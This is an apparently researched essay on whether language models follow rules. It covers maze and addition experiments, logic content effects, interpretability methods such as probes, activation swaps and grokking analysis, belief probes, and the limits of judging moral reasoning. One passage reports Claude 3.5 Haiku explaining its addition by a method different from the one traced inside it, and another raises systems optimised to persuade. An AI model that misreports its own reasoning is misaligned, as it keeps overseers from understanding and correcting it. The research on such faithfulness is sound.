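| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records: right paths | Swapped records: right paths |
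|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Same type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| With loops | Cave-like | 62.1% | 95.4% |

None of the correct paths found by the models trained on swapped records came with a valid record. Yet a model trained without records on mazes without loops found only 10 per cent of the paths on the same type of maze, so producing a record helped even when the record was irrelevant. *Position* (2025), a related paper, suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than from what the steps mean. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped records. Accuracy fell at first but recovered as the share approached 100 per cent.

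In one of the models trained on correct records, outcome training raised the share of correct paths on mazes with loops from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but lowered the share of those paths with a valid record of the steps from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

Valmeekam and colleagues describe the connection between right answers and valid records as weak, but some of their results do not support this. For the model trained on correct records of mazes without loops, 97.7 per cent of the right paths on similar mazes came with a valid record. For a similar model tested on longer problems than it had seen in training, the figure was about half. The experiment shows that intermediate text can improve answers without being valid reasoning about the problem. But it used one kind of puzzle and models with about 380 million parameters, so it does not establish that large models use ordinary mathematical working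 in this way. In such working, a wrong number often does change the answer.

### Adding longer numbers

Testing a model on longer problems than it trained on can help tell a general rule from a familiar pattern. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on 50,000 additions each and then gave them numbers with more digits. The rule for adding is the same whatever the length. The table shows how often the whole answer was right:

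| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

People also make more mistakes with longer numbers, since each extra column is another chance to slip, but occasional slips would make accuracy fall only gradually. If Lucie-7B, which was right 98.6 per cent of the time on numbers of up to 30 digits, had a small, constant chance of error in each column, it would still be right well over 90 per cent of the time on 34 digits. So the method it learned from the training sums was not column addition with occasional slips.

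The model may have failed because it misidentified which digits belonged in the same column. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate this problem from failing to apply the rule. They also trained Qwen3-0.6B with a method called Abacus, which labels each digit's column but provides no procedure for carrying. Its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer rose from zero to 34.2 per cent, so much of the original failure seems to have come from misaligning the digits. They consider this a positive result, but point out that the extra structure came from the researchers and not from the training sums.

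### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models can extract a general rule from a word problem. They took 214 problems from GSM8K and paired each with a problem that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the paired problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each.

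For each pair of problems, the researchers tested whether the model could solve the second problem directly, whether it could write the first as an expression such as (a − b − c)d, and whether it could get the second answer by putting the new numbers into its own expression. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly almost equally often, 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the time. But the larger model succeeded with its own expression 86.9 per cent of the time and the smaller one only 72.0 per cent, a difference the researchers would have missed if they had measured only direct answers.

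When Barman and colleagues replaced the largest quantity in each problem with a 13-digit number, Qwen3-32B's success at evaluating its own expressions fell to 43.5 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, though it still wrote the correct expression more than 85 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence against understanding the rule than it may seem, because someone who knows exactly what (a − b − c)d means could easily make a mistake multiplying a 13-digit number without a calculator. The researchers did not give the problems to people, so there is no human score for comparison.

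The same paper also reports more favourable results. Qwen3-8B combined up to five operations into the right algebraic expression in 99.8 per cent of problems when the researchers listed the operations. When given five examples, several of the smallest models were better at writing the expression for simple addition and subtraction problems than at finding the number.

In another test, the researchers gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its record was correct for only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it filled the running total with zeros, so its final recorded step implied a sum of 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

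Even so, as with the mazes, text that recorded the algorithm incorrectly seems to have helped. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B was right 39 per cent of the time when it kept a record and 26 per cent when it gave only the sum. It almost always correctly crossed off the digits it had dealt with, which may have helped it keep its place.

Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned to form and apply general rules. The models they tested are mostly small or old by current standards, and they ran the Qwen models with thinking mode off. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about what the best current systems can do than about whether a model can give right answers without applying the rule.

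### Believable conclusions

A rule of logic applies regardless of what an argument is about. Consider two arguments:

All dogs are animals. Some animals bark. So some dogs bark.

All cats are animals. Some animals bark. So some cats bark.

The two arguments have the same invalid form, because the animals that bark might be of some other kind. The first is easier to accept because its conclusion is true. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) defines this content effect as the human tendency to accept or reject an inference according to whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs, regardless of whether the inference is valid. The cancelled sixes can mislead a rater in the same way, since the true conclusion makes the step look better than it is.

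Language models show the effect too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models preferred plausible conclusions to implausible ones, regardless of validity. A 2026 competition measured the effect with 960 arguments, divided equally between valid and invalid ones with believable and unbelievable content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives its scoring formula:

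score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

CE is the measured content effect. If it is zero, the score equals the accuracy, and if it is 1, the score is 59 per cent of the accuracy. One entry, described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), translated each argument into formal logic and used a theorem prover instead of a language model to reach the verdict. The prover's verdict depends only on the argument's logical form, not on whether its content is believable.

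People show the same effect, so it is a poor reason to deny that models ever follow logical rules. Ozeki and colleagues tested models on arguments that agreed with common sense, contradicted it or used invented words. The models generally kept to valid patterns but showed human-like biases, and even the best sometimes failed to infer that an obligatory action is permitted. Psychologists commonly assume that people reason more easily about obligations than about what is known or possible, but the models did not consistently show that difference.

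For some inferences, it is unclear which answer should count as correct. People readily infer "You may travel to Japan" from "You may travel to Japan or France", but this inference is invalid in standard deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. The inference from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie" is valid in that logic, but sounds wrong. A model's answers can't match both the logic and ordinary judgement, and testing more models won't settle which is right. The conflict may come from translating the English sentences into logic, if "or" in a sentence about permission means something different from "or" in logic.

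### Following an altered rule

Researchers can also change a rule so that a model's background knowledge gives the wrong answer. For example, they might tell a model that "simplify" in this exercise means striking out shared digits. The right answer for 12/24 is then 1/4, and a model that writes 1/2 has not followed the instruction.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, replaced the conclusion of each rule, and the expected answer, with a random wrong one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.2 to 37.5 per cent on questions about family relationships, and from 99.7 to 8.2 per cent on questions about moderating harmful content. This suggests that the original rules had often prompted GPT-4o to recall what it had learned in training.

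But the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better with the altered rules than with the true ones on both sets. GPT-4o was probably no worse at applying a simple rule, so its low scores may partly reflect a stronger tendency to give true or safe answers. Sun and colleagues also found that training models on artificial rules helped them follow rules in the realistic tests, which is evidence that what they learned was not specific to the training examples. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

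### Choosing fractions that separate two methods

To find out whether a model strikes out shared digits or divides by common factors, a researcher needs fractions for which the two methods give different answers:

| Fraction | Striking out shared digits | Dividing by the largest common factor |
|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 13/39 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 23/35 | 2/5 | 23/35 |
| 21/49 | 21/49 | 3/7 |
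| 166/664 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The fraction 23/35 is useful because its numerator and denominator share a digit but have no common factor, and 21/49 is useful because they have a common factor but share no digit. The researcher should also use large, unfamiliar numbers, since a model may remember the answers for small ones. Large numbers alone are not enough, because striking out the sixes gives the correct answer, 1/4, for 166/664, 1666/6664 and every longer fraction in the series. A model could pass millions of these tests either by striking out shared digits or by dividing by common factors.

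A model that passes well-chosen tests isn't simplifying fractions just by striking out digits. But, as in Kripke's argument, its results so far would also fit other methods that fail only on untested fractions.

Testing a model on a random sample can put an upper limit on its likely error rate within a chosen range. Suppose a researcher draws 300 fractions at random from all those with numerators and denominators of up to six digits, and the model gets every one right. A model that got at least 1 per cent of the fractions in that range wrong would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. But a model that got one in 10,000 wrong would have only about a 3 per cent chance of making any mistake on the test. The sample also gives no limit on the error rate for fractions with seven digits.

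## Evidence from inside the model

A researcher who has a model's weights can give it a fraction and record every number it computes on the way to an answer, so she doesn't have to guess its method from its answers alone. But the record is enormous and unlabeled. Researchers make sense of it by training small programs to read information from it, by changing some of the numbers to see what happens, and by comparing the computation with an algorithm they already understand.

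### Reading a network's states

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of stages called layers. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some fact from the activations alone. For example, to test whether the activations contain information about common factors, a researcher could run the model on thousands of fractions, label each one by whether its top and bottom share a factor, and train a probe on half of them. If the probe labels the other half correctly, the activations contain that information.

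A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Similarly, a model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s might carry enough information about the two numbers for a probe to compute that they share a factor, even though the model never computes this itself.

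### Changing a network's states

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations and watching the output. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which erasing information about whether a subject is singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the verb form. They also describe Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip the piece on one square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

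An intervention can also test an explanation of a mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe classifies the subject as plural. If shifting the activations towards "singular" makes the model write the right verb, the mistake probably occurred because the model had represented the subject as plural. If the probe had classified the subject as singular throughout, the mistake probably arose elsewhere.

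### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from a single state to a whole algorithm. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can match each quantity in the algorithm to a part of the network such that changing the part always has the same effect as changing the quantity.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that it adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. For 1, 2 and 3, the stored result would be 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the stored result would be 9. The researchers copy the activations from where they think the network stores the 9 and paste them into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. They repeat the swap for all pairs of inputs, and do the same for the place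 that holds the third number.

Real networks rarely pass every such test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this measure to GPT-2 small, a language model, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the model might hold the three numbers separately, or it might have added any two of them or all three. The paper uses this task to show the problems with an algorithm that only sometimes matches a network.

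A swap could also separate the two ways of simplifying a fraction. If a network finds the largest common factor and divides by it, the factor for 24/36 is 12 and the answer is 2/3. For 18/30 the factor is 6. Pasting the state that holds 6 into the run on 24/36 should make the network write 4/6. A network that only strikes out shared digits would have no state that behaves this way. Although 4/6 is not in lowest terms, it would still confirm the hypothesis, because the swap tests whether the network follows the algorithm, whether or not the resulting answer is right.

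A serious weakness of the definition is that it doesn't require quantities to correspond to straight directions in the space of activations, though researchers usually look for ones that do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for finding a sentence's indirect object, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

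This resembles the rule-following problem, because the same activity fits any rule if interpretation is free enough. Restricting the search to simple matches avoids the problem, but Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how simple a match has to be. Their results still give some reason to think simple matches are meaningful. As training progressed, a simpler mapping was enough for a perfect match, so training had apparently put something in the network that the matches detect.

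### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-known complete account of a learned algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 60 + 70 is 17 because the count restarts after 113.

Such a network first memorises its training sums and does badly on all the others. Much later in training, it starts getting the others right, a change known as grokking. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trains on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and tests on the rest. It still treats the account by Nanda and colleagues as standard.

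The algorithm represents numbers as angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes its steps, in which w is an angle that fits a whole number of turns into 113 equal moves:

1. For the inputs a and b, find the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer on the clock.

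The network does this for several values of w and adds up the results, so the right answer stands out. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the weights and removing parts of the computation. They found that the circular algorithm developed gradually while the memorised answers were still in place, and that training then removed them.

A table of memorised answers and the circular algorithm fit the training sums equally well, as we would expect from the proof about f and g. Inspecting the network showed which of the two it had come to use, though running it on all 12,769 sums would have shown this too. Inspection is more valuable when there are too many possible inputs to test, but the networks that handle such inputs are usually much harder to understand.

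### Arithmetic in language models

Language models that learned from ordinary text seem to do arithmetic in a less orderly way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

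The method the model described is valid, and so is the one it apparently used, provided its estimate is accurate enough. The only number between 90 and 99 that ends in 5 is 95. The explanation is therefore correct arithmetic, but it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Because the model wrote the explanation after answering, the finding doesn't show that a chain of thought written beforehand would be equally misleading.

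*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that several language models relied on many simple heuristics to do arithmetic. Individual neurons respond to patterns, such as a number within a certain range, and each makes some answers more probable. Their combined effect produces the right answer. Millière and Buckner report a similar finding for Othello-GPT, which seems to track the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

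If a network works this way, there may be no single rule to call valid or invalid, but researchers can still ask which function the whole collection computes and where it differs from addition. A large enough collection might get every three-digit sum right and fail on longer ones, which would fit the sharp drop in accuracy that Barman and colleagues found when they used longer numbers.

### Logic and background knowledge

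Geiger and colleagues looked for the structure of logical inference in networks that classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread", because the second sentence means that every angry baker eats some bread. One network, based on the language model BERT, was right 88 per cent of the time, and an older design 46 per cent. The researchers swapped activations and found that the better network partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. They found no such structure in the weaker one.

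Later work found procedures that do not depend on particular content. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study in which Y. Wu and colleagues trained a network to follow variables through short programs. If a program sets a to 5, b to a and c to b, the network has to trace c back to 5. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but it later developed a mechanism that passed information along the chain, whatever the names and values were. Shea distinguishes this kind of general computation from association, though the network learned it from artificial programs rather than ordinary text.

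Models trained on text may have general reasoning procedures without always following them. Millière and Buckner cite evidence from G. Kim and colleagues (2025) that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. World knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit, especially when logic and belief conflict. This would explain why a model can apply a valid form of argument in one case but reject it when the conclusion is unbelievable.

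Whether world knowledge interferes with the correct answer depends on the question. Suppose, for example, that a model is given the argument "All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly." If someone asks whether the argument is valid, the syllogism circuit favours the right answer and world knowledge can cause an error. If they ask whether penguins can fly, the roles are reversed, even though the wiring is the same.

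### Detecting faulty steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect errors in a chain of thought from the computation behind each step. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model far behind the best current systems.

The researchers first replaced one type of component in each layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to give nearly the same output with at most 128 of its 131,072 features active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication. For each step the model wrote, the researchers worked backwards from its output to find the features and input tokens that had influenced it most. They represented these as points in a graph, connected by their influence on one another. They summarised each graph with measurements such as the number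 of active features, the strength of their activity and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was wrong.

The steps came from logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step. For logic and arithmetic, the researchers also asked the model that wrote the step to give the simplified expression it had reached, and a program checked whether that expression had the same value as the original. They kept a step only if the judge and the program agreed. For GSM8K, the labels came from the judge alone.

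Four of the researchers checked about 700 logic and arithmetic steps by hand. They agreed on 87.3 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.42. Their consensus agreed with the judge on 84.1 per cent, with a kappa of 0.26. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error. Zhao and colleagues removed such steps from the final data, so agreement on the rest was probably higher.

The table shows how well the method ranked faulty steps above correct ones. Guessing would score 50, and a score of 100 means every faulty step ranked above every correct one.

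| Steps | Share that were faulty | Classifier trained on the same kind of step | Classifier trained on arithmetic | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 75.9 | 61.6 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 57.0 | 62.6 |

Even the arithmetic score would not make a practical detector. To catch 95 per cent of the faulty steps, the classifier would also have to flag 37 per cent of the correct ones. Because so few steps were faulty, only about 3 in every 100 flagged steps would contain an error.

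The classifiers also transferred poorly from one kind of step to another. One trained on logic scored 44.4 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three kinds of step did nearly as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn different kinds of error. But if invalid reasoning changed a model's computation in one general way, training on one kind of error should have helped much more with the others.

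The classifier may be partly detecting how difficult a step is. It still scored 86.0 for arithmetic and 70.3 for GSM8K when the graphs were built from the moment before the model wrote a step. The model may sometimes be heading for an error already, or the graph may show that the step is of a kind the model often gets wrong.

In one case, the researchers found evidence that a feature had caused a mistake. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication, and when the researchers set it to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14 and went on to the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are single cases, but they give better evidence about causes than the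 classifier's scores do.

The labels limit what the logic and arithmetic classifiers could have learned, because no step that left the value unchanged was labelled faulty. The program's check compares values, so it would accept a step that replaced 16/64 with 1/4 by striking out the sixes. If the judge accepted the step too, the researchers would label it correct, and if the judge rejected it, they would discard it. Either way, the classifiers would not be trained on it as an example of an invalid step with a right result.

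### Crediting a model with beliefs

Some researchers hope to find out whether a model internally marks a sentence as true, regardless of what it writes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating an internal state as something like a belief. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state should usually be right about subjects on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
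- **Coherence:** if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat different wordings of the same claim alike.
- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the last requirement with a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Suppose researchers change the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state.

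Existing probes often fail the coherence requirement. Earlier researchers trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes did badly even after some training on other negated sentences. They had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. There is also some evidence against uniformity. Other researchers found that the direction that best separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

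Researchers can easily add negations to the data, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. To train or test a probe for accuracy, they need statements whose truth is well settled. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that for such statements, "true" may coincide with "accepted by the scientific community" or "true and easy to verify online". Coherence doesn't settle whether a probe tracks truth, because what most Westerners believe can also be roughly coherent.

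The disagreement between the rater view and its critics also applies to probes. Researchers can use statements that many people get wrong, like those in TruthfulQA, to separate truth from popular belief. To separate truth from expert acceptance, they would need true statements that experts reject, and they have no reliable way to label those. A probe that passed every available test might therefore be reading a state that tracks expert opinion. Such a probe would be useful for most practical purposes, but researchers could not use it to learn what the model would do where the experts are wrong.

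Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model trained on misleading text might reason well and still form false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. Their standard is therefore more useful for finding out what a model takes to be true than for judging how well it reasoned.

### Proving how accurate a network is

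Sampling can show that a network is probably accurate, but understanding its mechanism can sometimes turn this into a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. For each network they sought a theorem of the form:

average score over all inputs ≥ b

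There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows so quickly with problem size that it soon becomes impossible.

The networks paid more attention to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. Each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. A shorter proof checks the attention and the copying separately, then assumes that everything it doesn't explain behaves as badly as possible.

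| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check the main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the check | 70.2% | 2 million |

The bound of 95.3 per cent is proven for the whole range of inputs, while the perfect score comes from only 300 random fractions. Researchers can also use the bound to grade explanations. If an explanation leaves out something important, they have to assume the worst case for it in the proof, which lowers the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly for this reason.

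The main obstacle is activity that looks like noise. Small irregularities in different parts of the network may largely cancel out, but if they can't be explained, a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors can grow until the bound guarantees almost nothing. Larger networks have many more parts where this can happen, so a similar proof for a whole language model is unlikely soon.

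### What a mechanism leaves open

The researchers have to choose the theorem's scoring rule before they can prove anything. If they had chosen the smallest number as the right answer, a network that always gives the largest would be right only when all four numbers are the same, which happens once in 262,144 inputs. That could be proved just as rigorously, and the network's attention and copying would not change. The other methods also take their standard from outside the network. A probe learns from labels, a swap compares the network with an algorithm someone has proposed, and the classifier for faulty steps learned from a program's checks and another model's judgements.

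The network that adds on a circle shows why closer inspection would not remove this dependence. It outputs 17 for 60 + 70, which is right on a clock with 113 hours and wrong in ordinary addition. We could know every weight and every cosine and still not know which kind of addition it was supposed to do. The two kinds give the same answer whenever the total is less than 113, much as plus and quus agree for small numbers.

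A defender of the function-based account can reply, with good reason, that training, not the inspector, determines what the network is supposed to do. Training kept the circular mechanism because it gave the right answers on the clock, so giving those answers is its function, and 17 is correct. Inspection supports this reply by showing what information the states carry and how they contribute to the output.

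But a defender who gives this reply relies on the history of training, and so accepts that the present mechanism is not enough. That history can leave the same question open. Suppose a network with this mechanism had trained only on ordinary sums with totals below 113. Its states would have carried information about both the total and the position on the clock, because the two were always the same. If it then answered 17 for 60 + 70, the defender could say that its states had the function of tracking the total and had now misrepresented it, or that they had the function of tracking the position on the clock and had done so accurately.

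On the first description, the function explains why ordinary addition is the standard for this network, so it is what was earlier called the ground of the correctness condition. On the second, nothing inside the network has gone wrong, but 17 is still a wrong answer to the sum its trainers set. On both descriptions, 60 + 70 is 130, and that doesn't depend on the weights or the training history.

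## Reasoning with no proof or outcome to check it

We can check a network's answer to 60 + 70 by doing the addition, but no calculation or later event can settle whether it is wrong to experiment on pigs, whether people have free will or what a vague law requires. People still ask language models such questions, and the models give reasons for their answers. The view that rater agreement is the only standard for correct reasoning is strongest in these cases.

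### A moral argument taken apart

Suppose someone asks a model whether a planned medical experiment on pigs is wrong, and the model writes:

1. It is wrong to make an animal suffer severely unless the expected benefit outweighs the suffering.
2. This experiment would make pigs suffer severely.
3. Its expected benefit does not outweigh their suffering.
4. So the experiment is wrong.

The last step is valid. Write S(x) for "x makes an animal suffer severely", B(x) for "the expected benefit of x outweighs the suffering", W(x) for "x is wrong", and e for the experiment:

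for all x, if S(x) and not B(x), then W(x)

S(e), and not B(e)

therefore W(e)

Lean's kernel would accept this step whatever W means. A program could also detect the error if a model wrote "Wrong acts cause suffering, and this experiment causes suffering, so it is wrong." That form of argument is invalid because acts that aren't wrong, such as a visit to the dentist, can cause suffering too. But a rater who already opposes the experiment may accept the argument.

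Vets can gather evidence for premise 2. Premise 3 depends on both evidence and a judgement. Researchers can estimate how many patients a drug might help, but that estimate doesn't settle how much a pig's pain matters compared with a patient's. Premise 1 is a principle, and nobody knows of an experiment that would test it.

Someone can agree that the argument is valid and still reject its conclusion. If they are convinced that the experiment is permissible, they can infer that premise 1 or 3 is false. Logic rules out only the combination of accepting all three premises and denying the conclusion.

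### What could make the premises right

Philosophers have proposed several standards for claims like premise 3, and the standards differ most clearly over what they imply when experts disagree.

| Standard | What makes premise 3 correct | If two experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent facts | The pigs' suffering counts for that much, whatever anyone thinks | At least one of them is wrong |
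| Reflective equilibrium | It fits the reasoner's other judgements and principles, after revision | Each may be right by their own standard |
| Ideal agreement | Informed, impartial people with unlimited time would accept it | One is wrong, unless such people would disagree too |
| Norms of a practice | The accepted rules and reasons of the practice support it | One has misapplied the norms, or they leave the question open |

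In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog answers the obvious objection that nobody could discover independent moral facts by arguing that people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the belief about stars extends physical theories that have passed many tests. A better example from the post is that people know the universe is billions of years old, not five minutes old with a misleading appearance of age. No test favours the first hypothesis over the second, so this knowledge depends on a judgement about which hypotheses are reasonable. But nearly everyone shares that judgement, while people disagree about moral questions such as how pigs should be treated.

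The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, describes reflective equilibrium in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). A thinker compares a general principle with her intuitive judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Someone who thinks it is fine to experiment on pigs but not on dogs may find no principle that separates the two, and would then have to give up one of those judgements. A view that every rater holds can therefore fail this standard. But people who start from different judgements may reach stable results that contradict each other, and a system that ignores animals altogether might be coherent. In a comment on Carlsmith's paper, one reader cites critiques by Peter Singer, Jeff McMahan and others, and suspects that it would be a mistake to make reflective equilibrium part of the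 definition of the philosophy AI systems should do.

Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the pigs. He thinks people may still want a model to extend it their way, simply because that way is theirs. He accepts that this raises the question of whose way the model should follow.

Ideal agreement is a different standard from the agreement of actual raters. Suppose ten ethicists unanimously approve the experiment, but none of them knows that a test on cultured cells would give the same results. If they would object once they knew, their approval is wrong by the standard of ideal agreement. The community view of rules had no standard by which the whole community could be wrong, and ideal agreement supplies one. Nobody has given the ideal verdict, so the judgments of actual raters are only evidence of what it would be.

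The ideal conditions are hard to describe. An impartial judge might weigh a pig's pain the same as a person's, or be impartial only between people, and choosing between these descriptions already decides much of premise 3. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an AI system could verify what people would value under ideal conditions. It could do so only after someone had specified the conditions, and no one can put ten ethicists in those conditions to see what they would value. Still, if no calculation explains why informed people would agree about pigs, as one does for 12/24, being correct about pigs may consist only in that agreement.

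Law is the clearest case of a standard that belongs to a practice. If a statute forbids causing animals "unnecessary suffering", a lawyer who argues that an animal experiment breaks it has to reason from the wording, earlier cases and the authority of different courts. She can get these wrong even if her colleagues agree with her. A supreme court's ruling ends the dispute, but a later court may overrule it as mistaken, which would make little sense if a ruling were correct just because the court issued it. These norms concern what the law requires, not whether the law is good. Ethics also probably has no single practice with norms as definite as a legal system's.

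### Good arguments and persuasive ones

Whatever the standard is, people need some way to tell whether a model's reasoning meets it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in AI and philosophy, contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate. In philosophy, perhaps no fixed number of arguments and counterarguments is enough to settle a question. He compares philosophy to a computer that may go back and change its earlier output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final output is right, but an observer never knows whether the latest change was the last.

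Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of past arguments. A developer might train a model on people's evaluations and then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai doubts this is safe, because it leaves out the other two parts. It would fix people's current way of evaluating arguments in place, although philosophers regularly revise theirs.

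One reader replied that developers could build increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and check them against each other and against human reasoning kept out of training. The reader argued that people could start to trust the models if they kept rating one another's answers acceptable as they improved. Dai answered that developers could easily miss an error nobody knew to test for, including a whole class of problems nobody had yet thought of.

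In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators then did badly. Anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, so developers got quick feedback, and Dai later noted that the hands had become much better. Bad philosophy is much harder to recognise. A commenter objected that this is only one case of a general problem, since training on human feedback can favour anything that merely looks good, such as a harmful economic policy. Dai replied that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but people may not know how to defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments from systems optimised to persuade.

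*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out an opposing view. Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, holds that philosophy is a science, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from each other. If so, systems that can do science should be able to do philosophy. The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter asks why, if Williamson is right, philosophy has nothing like the formal logic developed for mathematics.

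In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith raises the same problem for research on making AI systems safe. He distinguishes work that people can judge by a number, work they can judge by experiments or formal methods, and "conceptual research", such as philosophy and long-range speculation about the future, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks people's record in conceptual research looks weak because experts still disagree, but he believes that thinking provides some signal.

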